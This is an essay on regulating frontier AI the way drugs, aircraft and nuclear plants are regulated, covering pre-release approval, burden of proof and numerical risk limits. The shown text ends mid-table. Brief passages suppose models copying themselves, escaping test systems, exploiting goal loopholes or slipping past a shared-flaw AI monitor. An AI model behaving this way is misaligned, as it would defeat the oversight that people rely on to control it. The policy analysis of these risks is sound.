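# Drug, aviation and nuclear regulation as models in AI scientists' policy advocacy

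## The case for regulating AI like other dangerous technologies

Several well-known AI researchers argue that governments should regulate advanced AI much as they regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear power plants. The developer would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and in some versions the remaining risk would have to fall below a stated limit. In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, made one of the plainest statements of the argument in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

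In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell replied to commentators who think AI is impossible to regulate or that it is too late to try. He wrote that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches with reasonable success. Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches face far more rules than AI systems do. In all four areas, he wrote, a product must meet specified safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell it, and the provider has to show that it does. Russell accepted that this might turn out to be impossible, writing "so be it".

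The principle fits sandwiches only loosely, since governments license and inspect kitchens rather than approve individual sandwiches. Russell himself raised a bigger problem in the next paragraph. He wrote that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only those AI systems that pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to such a risk. Regulators also can't prescribe a template with reasonably guaranteed safety properties, as they do with standard reactor designs. The main methods for making language models behave rely on feedback about their answers, from people or from another AI. Russell thought these methods so porous that, as reactors, they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

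"So be it" covers the case where a provider fails the test. But nobody could write a test for the risk that worries Russell most, so a regulator with only the principle would have nothing to apply.

Under Russell's fallback, governments would license providers and register hardware, software and possibly large training runs (the computing jobs that produce a model). He thought this need not be onerous, since about 50,000 new restaurants open in the US every year even though each needs about ten permits. He also listed behaviours that should get a system withdrawn from the market immediately, including copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and giving guidance on biological weapons. Providers would have to build in a way to shut down a system and any copies of it. Russell said explicitly that these requirements are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

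They are also stricter than they sound. Russell described cases in which ChatGPT had invented accusations against real people, including a false claim that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. Read literally, the rule on defamation would have taken ChatGPT off the market in 2023. Russell seems to have intended this: according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, he told the senators that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour "is no excuse". He put investment in start-ups pursuing human-level AI at roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation, and no public agency could match that. But a company might go bankrupt if it had to keep its product off the market until it could show the fault would never recur, so it would spend its own money on understanding its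 systems.

### Before release, after harm, and who has to prove what

The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI models. Such a model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into many different products. Large language models are the main example. A developer trains one to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjusts it so that its answers are more useful and less offensive. The same model can then draft a contract, write software or explain a laboratory procedure, though nobody designed it for any one of these. A narrow system, by contrast, does the job its developer built it for. Most of the proposals are aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. (Russell's testimony uses "general-purpose AI" for something stronger, a machine that matches or exceeds people in every relevant dimension. He did not think the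 language models of 2023 qualified.)

Some rules require a product to meet a condition before release, such as passing a test, obtaining a licence or getting a regulator's consent. Others let a company release what it likes, then impose damages, fines or a recall if the product causes harm. Many regimes combine the two. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, testified alongside Russell and asked for both. He described testing before release as "basically prior restraint", and also wanted a power of recall because he expected at least one model to pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe.

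The case for acting early rests mostly on the risk of irreversible harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal and the third witness that day, made this argument in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). An AI system given a badly specified goal may find loopholes in it, and developers tend to fix loopholes only after a system has exploited them. This is tolerable with a weak system. With a system more capable than people, Bengio warned, each loophole could cause major or irreparable harm before it was fixed, and society might get only a few chances. Liability law has a related weakness, since it works only if the victims can still sue and the company can still pay. These arguments depend on believing that catastrophe is a real possibility. The three witnesses did, and two months earlier had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from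 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who expects only ordinary, compensable harms has much less reason to want regulators to step in before harm occurs.

Testing before release also has a practical limit. Amodei told the senators that it is hard to detect everything bad a model can do without first deploying it widely, "which is what creates the risk". A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release measure how developers build a system and how it performs in evaluation, while regulators should care about what it does in the world. That seems a good reason to monitor models after release, but a weaker reason to drop the tests, because a test that misses some dangerous models can still catch others. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for both in a statement to a Senate forum.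 *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) calls for independent audits and a licence before deployment, followed by monitoring for as long as the system is in use. Tegmark compared this monitoring, generally known as post-market surveillance, to the duty of drug companies to track side effects.

The burden of proof, which is separate from timing, determines whether a company must show that its product is safe or a regulator must show that it is dangerous. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company has tested a new model for three months, found nothing alarming, and cannot explain why the model behaves as it does. The company could sell the model if the regulator had to prove danger, but not if the company had to prove safety.

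In 2023, Bengio wrote that none of the advanced AI systems of the time was demonstrably safe against loss of control, and he wanted governments to ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". Together, these positions could have kept every frontier model off the market, depending on how "powerful" was defined. Tegmark explicitly put the burden of proof on developers, saying that they should not deploy a system without proof that it is suitable for deployment. He considers systems far beyond human ability uncontrollable by definition, and would refuse to license even their development until adequate safeguards exist.

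Russell even suggested that hardware could enforce the burden. Computers today run almost any program unless something flags it as malicious. He proposed machines that would run only software they could check was safe, at first by looking for an authorised producer's digital signature and eventually by verifying a mathematical proof supplied with it. He conceded that the switch would be a huge undertaking.

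### What each industry has to lend

People who mention medicines, reactors and aircraft in one breath are usually borrowing different things from each.

Drug regulation offers a gate. A company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and agreed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, wants an approval system of this kind for AI, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime three years earlier. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.)

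Nuclear regulation adds a numerical limit, called a risk threshold, which requires reactor designers to show that a severe accident is rarer than a stated frequency. Russell offered this to the senators as an example of the kind of standard a mature science of AI safety might reach.

Aviation offers a model for certification, in which regulators formally find that a design meets published technical requirements, and for routinely learning from accidents. Amodei asked the senators to imagine that flight had been invented a few years ago and that they were looking at large machines with little idea of what makes them crash. He said they should design a system in which each new lesson about safety automatically feeds into the rules.

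A government could adopt any one of these approaches without the others. It could approve or refuse each AI model by weighing benefits and harms, without setting a numerical limit, or it could require companies to report incidents without requiring prior approval. The aviation approach relies on learning from accidents, which is possible only if someone survives to learn from them. This limitation matters more for AI than for aircraft. The approach suits the smaller failures of AI systems well, but it does little to prevent the catastrophe that Bengio and Russell most want to avoid, except where small failures give warning of large ones.

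| Researcher | When | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | May 2023 | Drug approval, at a congressional hearing |
| Russell | July 2023 | Nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | Aviation's incident reports and medicine's ethics boards, at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing |
| Tegmark | October 2023 | Drug and aviation regulators, and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a warning |
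| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | Drug approval, in an interview that Shibu reported |

Bengio is the weakest example of the five. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, brought up the Federal Aviation Administration's accident reports and asked whether AI companies should have a similar reporting duty. Bengio answered "Absolutely". Bengio himself made the comparison with medicine, but he applied it to universities, which he thought should review AI research for danger as they already review biological research. He has put more emphasis on international rules, and in October 2026 he and Hinton joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

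AI developers have also made these comparisons. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei likened future models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if they are badly designed. By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also suggested reforming the FDA, one of the models for AI regulation, so that it approves AI-discovered drugs faster.

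### Three uses of an analogy

How close the resemblance between AI and a reactor or a drug needs to be depends on what the analogy is for.

Russell's list of four industries serves mainly to show that regulation is possible. He was answering people who had called it hopeless, so he needed only to show that governments have managed other risky and complicated things. His examples, which include sandwiches, need not resemble AI. But the list does not show how much regulation would reduce the risk from AI. Bengio told the senators that the right rules might cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". He attributed this figure to his own calculations but did not show them, so it is best read as an expression of confidence. He added that rules would not eliminate the risk, because some people would ignore them.

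Researchers can also use an analogy to shift the burden of proof. The argument is roughly that societies already make the manufacturers of drugs and reactors prove safety, so consistency requires the same of a company whose product might do comparable damage. This depends on AI resembling the precedents in the scale of the possible harm, and it matters little that a language model works nothing like a reactor. An opponent can answer that the harm is smaller than the researchers fear, or that holding back useful systems would do more harm than good.

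The most demanding use of these regulatory models is to supply a design, meaning the trials, thresholds and certificates that an AI regulator would copy. The details matter here because a regulator needs a product it can define, a way to test it, and an agreed standard for passing. Russell's admission about the missing criterion weakens this use. Amodei similarly warned that without the ability to measure the risk, any regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

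An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by a critic of the whole approach, argues that drug-style approval for tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a term Amodei used in favour of testing before release. If the argument is right, it would be a serious obstacle to requiring approval before release in the United States. It would not count against voluntary testing, common standards or sharing information about threats, all of which the essay supports and which resemble aviation regulation more than drug regulation.

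The difficulty of measuring AI risk may rule out a nuclear-style numerical limit for now, since a regulator cannot enforce a limit on something nobody can estimate. The regulator still has to decide what to do with a model in the meantime. If nobody can say how dangerous the model is, whoever has the burden of proof loses, and Russell, Bengio and Tegmark all want the developer to bear that burden.

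## Drug regulation: proof of safety before release

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs the FDA's permission twice, first to test it on people and later to sell it. Calls for an "FDA for AI" are nearly always about permission to sell, though permission to test may matter as much.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals to get a rough idea of what it does in a living body and at what dose it becomes poisonous. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for the first human trial in an Investigational New Drug application. According to the FDA's public guide to drug development, the agency has 30 days to review the plan and can put the trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk.

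Human drug trials run in three phases, which Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, described on *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast about how other fields test risky products. In phase I, people without the disease take the drug while researchers look for toxic effects. In phase II, patients with the disease take it, and researchers often compare them with patients who don't take it, which gives a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase III consists mainly of large randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the drug. These trials are very expensive and usually provide the main evidence for the FDA's decision.

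The FDA's guide gives typical figures for each phase:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

On these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials would get through all three phases, though this may be too low. In *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* (2019), Wong, Siah and Lo analysed records of more than 21,000 compounds and estimated that about 14% reach approval. On either estimate, most drugs drop out during testing, before the FDA decides whether to approve them.

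If phase III goes well, the company submits a New Drug Application, a huge dossier of trial results, manufacturing data and proposed labelling. The FDA usually takes 6 to 10 months to decide on it. Companies run the trials (Carpenter called the belief that the FDA runs them the biggest myth about the trials), but the agency has a large say in what they measure. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) describes how FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on "end points", the outcomes that will count as success, such as survival after five years. Where that would take too long to measure, the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumour, which researchers can measure sooner and hope will predict survival.

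"Proof of safety" loosely describes what the FDA requires. The agency weighs risks against benefits, so it approves cancer drugs with side effects it would not accept in a headache pill. It approves each drug for a particular disease, dose and way of taking it, and the company can add other diseases later if it has evidence for them.

After approval the FDA can require more studies, known as phase IV trials. Doctors, insurers and drug companies report suspected side effects, and the agency searches electronic health records for patterns of harm. It can then change the label or take the drug off the market.

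In a 2014 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg examined the 20 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Clinical development took a median of 7.5 years for drugs given standard review and 5.1 years for those given expedited review.

### Why the tests need a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling it.

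Many rules provide for testing or a regulatory veto, but not both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required some developers to report test results to the government but gave no agency the power to stop a release. Many other rules control who may enter a market but don't base that decision on experiments the regulator has specified. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the veto are more valuable together, because the veto gives the regulator leverage over how firms test and the results give it evidence for deciding whether to block a release.

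The combination also changes how much testing a firm does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would earn $100 million from a drug that works and lose $50 million in lawsuits and reputation from one that proves harmful. Launching the drug pays, on average, if the company thinks it has a better than one in three chance of working. A regulator that also counts the injuries to patients might put the loss at $300 million, and would then want at least a three in four chance. If the evidence so far suggests even odds, the company would launch the drug in an unregulated market, but under approval regulation it has to run another trial or give up.

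The economic models that Carpenter and Ezell draw on are more elaborate but have the same basic result. The firm tests more because the regulator sets a higher bar than the firm would. Most of the system's cost therefore comes from the experiments, and very little from the regulator's decision. Russell's hope that AI companies would pay for research into their own systems depends on the same effect.

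The mechanism works only if another trial could change the odds. If no available test could move the estimate from one in two to three in four, the veto would keep the product off the market without producing any extra knowledge. The condition usually holds for drugs, but it is much less clear whether it holds for the catastrophic risks of AI. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the model would fit frontier AI without substantial changes.

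Their other incentive comes from a firm's future products. A drug company typically earns more from its newest drugs than its older ones, partly because of patents, so its profits depend on future approvals. A good reputation with the FDA can make those approvals more likely and faster, which gives even a rich company a reason not to hide a bad result. This incentive probably carries over well to AI. Frontier developers make much of their money from recent models and expect to release more, so they would face the same regulator again within months.

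### What Marcus and Hinton asked for

Gary Marcus brought the idea to the Senate in May 2023, when he testified alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Carpenter and Ezell quote Marcus as wanting an FDA-like regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit". His proposal closely followed drug regulation, since a system would be tested before wide release and could pass despite some risk if it did enough good. Altman's proposal was closer to licensing developers. He wanted an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model would have to pass, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild".

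The comparison was already several years old. The AI Now Institute's review of earlier proposals includes one by Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms. This may be the best argument for choosing drugs as the model. Doctors have used many medicines for decades without knowing exactly how they work, because a randomised trial can show that a medicine works even when nobody can explain why. A regulator modelled on the FDA would likewise judge a language model by what happened when people used it, without waiting for an explanation of its inner workings, which might take a very long time. Russell also called for FDA-style trials of algorithms, in an article with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. They wanted psychologists and sociologists on the staff, and lighter scrutiny for less important code, much as the FDA regulates nutritional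 supplements less strictly than drugs.

Hinton also appealed to drug regulation on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he said that drug companies have to do a great deal of work and spend something like a billion dollars to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least as much.

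Hinton had recently attended a briefing for senators in Washington, led by Senator Bernie Sanders on 16 September (Here and Now, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026). According to 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a longer Chinese summary of the interview, the FDA idea came up at the briefing and Hinton agreed with it. He came away slightly more hopeful about politicians, but noted that the senators who attend such a meeting are the ones who already worry about AI.

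Hinton's case, as 虎嗅网 summarises it, is mostly that developers should carry the burden of proof and have someone independent assess their evidence. He doesn't want to stop AI because he thinks doing so is impossible and would throw away too much of value. He compares regulation to a steering wheel more than to a brake. He also expects resistance, since AI companies usually say they favour sensible regulation but then object to specific rules.

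Hinton has also described a more modest minimum. In a CNN interview covered in The Daily Beast's *Godfather of AI Sounds Alarm on Trump’s Crazy Tech Strategy*, he said "the very least" the government could do was insist on significant testing of chatbots by the big companies that release them. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, that would be testing without a veto. It would be easier to introduce, but a company could still release a chatbot after poor test results.

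An exact copy of the FDA would also be hard to reconcile with Hinton's sense of urgency. He guessed in the podcast that only a year or two might remain before the situation became much worse. Clinical development of a typical drug takes several times as long, and the FDA took more than half a century to acquire its main powers. Congress regulated drug labels in 1906 and, after drug disasters, required evidence of safety in 1938 and of efficacy in 1962. If Hinton is right about the timing, he needs a regulator that puts the burden of proof on developers, as the FDA does, but whose procedure takes weeks or months.

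### The information that approval produces

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is often critical of large technology companies, worked with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to examine the comparison between drug and AI regulation. It takes no position on whether the US needs a new AI agency, and it considers "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. Its short memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, argues that people misunderstand what the FDA is good for. The memo puts at least as much weight on the knowledge the FDA makes companies produce as on the role people associate with the agency, keeping dangerous drugs off the market.

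Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the project, has argued that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out, which is the mechanism in Carpenter's theory. Before then, the industry was largely opaque. Now companies have to document their reasoning throughout development and give the FDA large amounts of internal material, parts of which the agency publishes in a form the public can read. A 2007 law required the agency to publish the analysis behind its approvals and companies to share some of their data.

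Carpenter made a similar point in Microsoft's podcast. A patient who takes a drug and recovers can't tell whether the drug was responsible, and even doctors have trouble judging from the cases they see. He thinks that without the FDA's veto, companies would run fewer randomised trials and everyone would know less about what works. He would like people to talk less about trading speed against safety and more about confidence, because a market for medicines depends on people having good reason to trust the medicines.

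This is a plausible reading of history, but taken alone it gives the FDA a little too much credit. Carpenter and Ezell note that the agency's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental design, and that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced its view of phased trials. The FDA made good methods compulsory but didn't have to invent most of them. An AI regulator would start with a much less developed science of testing, so it would have to invent more of the methods itself or pay others to do it.

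The AI Now Institute contrasts clinical trials with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company that red-teams its own model generally chooses the methods and measures, and outsiders see little of the process. Red teaming also looks only for faults, so it can't establish that a product does what the company promises. The institute thinks regulators should demand evidence of benefit as well, because nobody can decide whether a product's risks are worth taking without knowing its benefits.

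That argument is stronger for a hiring tool than for the dangers that worry Hinton and Russell. The patient who accepts the side effects of chemotherapy is also the one it may cure. The institute stresses that AI often works differently, because an employer or government agency buys the system and other people bear the consequences of its errors. In a catastrophe, nearly everyone at risk would be a bystander. An FDA-style weighing of risks and benefits could lead to approval of a very useful model despite a small chance of disaster, which is what some of the advocates want to prevent. Tegmark's demand for proof before deployment is stricter than any standard the FDA applies to cancer drugs.

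### A drug-style procedure for a frontier model

In theory, the parts of drug approval translate fairly easily into steps for a frontier model. The dossier, for instance, could contain a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several of these steps already exist in some form, though they are usually voluntary for developers.

| Step for a drug | Possible step for a frontier model | Counterpart in 2026 |
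|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests inside an isolated computer system | Developers run such tests, largely to their own design |
| Permission to test on people | Permission to connect the model to the internet or let outsiders use it | None in US or EU law |
| Trials in phases I to III | Access for a few testers, then selected customers, then the public | Some developers stage access and decide for themselves when to widen it |
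| End points agreed in advance | Pass marks that the developer and regulator fix before testing | Developers' own thresholds |
| Dossier | A safety case and all test results, including the bad ones | Published summaries, and documentation under the EU's AI Act |
| Decision | Consent to release the model for stated uses with stated safeguards | None in US or EU law for general-purpose models |
| Monitoring | A duty to report harm, and a regulator with the power to withdraw the model | Duties to report serious incidents in the EU and under California's 2025 law on frontier AI |

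The gap in the second row is easy to overlook because AI companies test their models in-house, without recruiting volunteers. The podcast's host asked Hinton whether a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release could escape on its own. According to 虎嗅网, he gave no definite answer, but said that a stored model file does nothing and that the danger begins when the company runs the model to test it. A regulator that only approved releases would step in after the danger had begun. In the equivalent case under drug law, a toxic compound in a freezer harms nobody, and the FDA steps in when the company wants to give it to the first volunteer.

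Even with both permissions in place, staged access to AI models would protect people less well than staged drug trials do. A drug that turns out to be poisonous in phase I can hurt at most a hundred or so people before researchers stop the trial. Staged access can work the same way for AI harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, because a small trial might reveal the problem while few people are exposed to it. It offers much less protection against a model that escapes its test system, or against one user among the first hundred who gets help with a biological weapon, because the size of the trial doesn't limit how many people could be harmed.

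Fixing the end points beforehand seems more promising. A developer that decides what counts as a pass after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to release the model, particularly when a competitor has just released one. A regulator could require the developer to register its tests and pass marks first and to submit every result afterwards. Some tests could be randomised. Researchers might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that requires the same skills as making a weapon.

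Such a test would measure a surrogate end point. The regulator wants to know whether the model will contribute to an attack, but can only measure whether it makes people better at a related task. A capability threshold, meaning a level of ability that triggers safety measures, is also a surrogate. The FDA has checked some of its surrogates against later deaths, but nobody can yet check a capability threshold against a record of AI catastrophes, which the system is meant to prevent.

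The FDA approves a drug for one disease at a time, and the approval also covers the dose and how the drug is taken. Approval by disease may be hard to copy for a general-purpose model, which has no single use. For this reason, the AI Now Institute thinks the FDA approach translates best to finished applications. The limits on dose and how a drug is taken do have a reasonable equivalent. A regulator could, for example, allow a model only for customers who have proved their identity, or only without the ability to run code on other computers.

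Developers sometimes refuse to release their own products. IT之家 reported that, by the time of Hinton's interview, OpenAI had shelved its newest model because tests had raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. This is some evidence that the tests can find faults serious enough to stop a release. But OpenAI was deciding about a product it had designed and stood to profit from, and a rival with similar results could have decided differently.

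A regulator with a veto would also need money. The AI Now Institute puts the FDA's 2024 budget at $7.2 billion and the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 budget at $430 million. The commission has done much of the enforcement against AI companies under existing US law. Part of the FDA's money comes from fees that drug companies pay for reviews. The institute worries that this gives the industry leverage over the agency, because the FDA has to account to the companies for how it spends the fees.

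### What happens after approval

The FDA is strongest just before a drug goes on sale. The AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power to act, and how well it has used that power, both drop significantly afterwards. Moore and Furberg studied the drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies once the drugs were on the market. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26. Some of the remaining studies may have been long ones that were still running. Even so, doctors had been prescribing the drugs for about five years without the promised answers to more than two-thirds of the questions the FDA had left open at approval.

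Carpenter's theory offers an explanation. A company that delays a study before approval delays its own income, but after approval it receives that income whether or not it finishes the study. The FDA can still threaten to withdraw the drug, but withdrawal would take it away from patients who may depend on it. Carpenter told Microsoft's interviewer that he is open to smaller trials and greater use of surrogate end points, provided there is some follow-up. Given the record on follow-up, that condition is hard to meet.

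Reliance on surrogates would be a serious weakness to copy, since an AI regulator would have to depend on them from the start. Medicine also has a second safeguard, because doctors can decline to prescribe a drug they distrust and insurers can decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute sees nothing as well developed in AI, where it is also harder to trace a harm to the component that caused it. AI developers may also update a model every few weeks, whereas a pill stays the same from one year to the next.

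Because developers release new models so quickly, an AI regulator could enforce follow-up studies more easily than the FDA can. It could refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had finished the studies it owed on the last one. Approvals that expire after a year would have a similar effect. Neither measure would help if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model after the approval lapsed.

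## Nuclear regulation: a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe

Nuclear regulators have numerical limits on acceptable risk, and designers estimate before a plant is built whether it would meet them. Russell and Tegmark both want something similar for AI. The FDA, by contrast, has no single limit and decides drug by drug whether the benefits justify the risks.

### How regulators came to use numbers

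Early reactor regulation had no numerical limit on risk. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers imagined a set of serious accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and designed the plant to withstand them. They also relied on defence in depth, which means using several independent barriers so that one failure would not release radiation. Nobody calculated the remaining risk, because there was no method for doing so.

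In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested relating the acceptable frequency of an accident to its size, which he measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study provided a method for estimating these frequencies at commercial reactors. A year later the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety told Congress that a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

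These suggestions became policy only after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, and the NRC tested one version from 1983 before adopting the final one in 1986.

The 1986 goals are set relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. The nuclear industry's later guidance converts these percentages into annual risks of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for death from cancer.

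A reactor designer can't easily use goals like these, which depend on the site and on who lives nearby, so NRC staff rely on two substitutes. Core damage, in which the reactor loses cooling and the fuel may melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which a lot of radiation escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so a hundred reactors that each just met the first figure would have about one core damage accident a century.) The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of 1 in a million per year for any large release. Staff struggled to define "large" and gave up in 1993, partly because every definition they tried made the limit far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent.

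The American figures are less binding than people who cite them tend to assume. In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that the estimates were too uncertain to make the numerical objectives licensing requirements. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole make reactors safe enough, and it has not revised the policy since 1986. When the industry adopted a core damage target for new designs that was ten times stricter, the NRC welcomed it but declined to make it a rule.

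Numerical measures of risk may be growing more important in nuclear regulation. Part 53, a new licensing framework, requires applicants to demonstrate safety partly through "comprehensive risk metrics", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In July 2026, the NRC proposed a rule with "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for reactor safety assessments, outlined in its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

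### Britain's limits, and whose risk they measure

Britain's figures resulted from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, still uses this framework. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

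AI researchers sometimes misquote these figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives them as risks of death "per plant-year". In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the guide its inspectors use, they are one person's yearly risk of death from accidents at a whole site, which may contain several facilities. The confusion may come from a neighbouring target that applies the same two numbers to a single facility. That target limits how often accidents could expose someone off the site to more than 1,000 millisieverts of radiation, a thousand times the legal yearly limit for the public.

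A limit on individual risk doesn't restrict how many people share that risk. If 10,000 people living near a reactor each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it each year, one of them would die every year on average. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 per year for the site and a lower level of 1 in 10 million. No reactor could cause an accident that kills everyone, and the regulator has no target for one.

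Most of Britain's figures have no legal force. The law requires operators to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, so a company that has reached the lower level must still make any further improvement that is reasonable. ONR also tells inspectors to avoid arguments about refining a calculation to get under a target, since a small change in an estimate doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. ONR's draft revision, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the figures but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level", the point below which inspectors should stop pressing for improvements.

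Designers calculate whether their reactors meet these numbers. EDF Energy, for example, estimated the risk that different kinds of release from its UK EPR reactor would pose to someone living off the site, added up these risks, and compared the total with the British targets.

### How to estimate an accident that has never happened

Such estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts work out which failures would have to coincide to cause an accident, estimate the chance of each, and combine the probabilities.

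Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor has a fault requiring emergency cooling once in 100 years. The main cooling system fails once in every 1,000 times that it has to start, and the backup fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all cooling is

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

Engineers can check whether a reactor meets this limit without waiting 10 million years. Faults and pump failures happen often enough to count, and the analysis combines the counts to estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen.

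Now suppose that one cause, such as a flood or a power cut, can disable both cooling systems. On the occasions when the main system has failed, the backup now fails one time in ten. The sum becomes

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

The accident is ten times as likely, but testing each part separately would not reveal this, because the backup might still fail only one time in 100 when engineers test it by itself. Real plants have this weakness too. NRC (1995) credited the method with helping to shape its rules on station blackout, in which a plant loses the electricity supply that many of its safety systems share.

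In a full assessment, analysts add up the probabilities of many such chains and then estimate what would follow each accident. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and the containment building fails in one in ten of those accidents, a release happens once in 100,000 years. Analysts can also estimate where the wind would carry the radiation and how many people would die.

An AI version of this calculation might start with the chance that a model attempts something dangerous, then multiply it by the chance that a monitoring system misses the attempt and the chance that staff can't stop it. Shared causes of failure would be a serious concern. Some developers use one AI model to watch another, and if both came from the same training process, the flaw that made the first misbehave might also make the second overlook the misbehavior. The structure of the calculation carries over to AI fairly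 easily, but it is unclear whether anyone could supply trustworthy probabilities.

### Russell's limit for extinction

By December 2025 Russell was using the nuclear limit to derive one for AI, as Whitworth reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Russell argued that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Whitworth lists estimates of the risk of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies: 25% from Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk of xAI and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

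His figure for meltdowns is much stricter than most official ones:

| Source | Event | Yearly figure |
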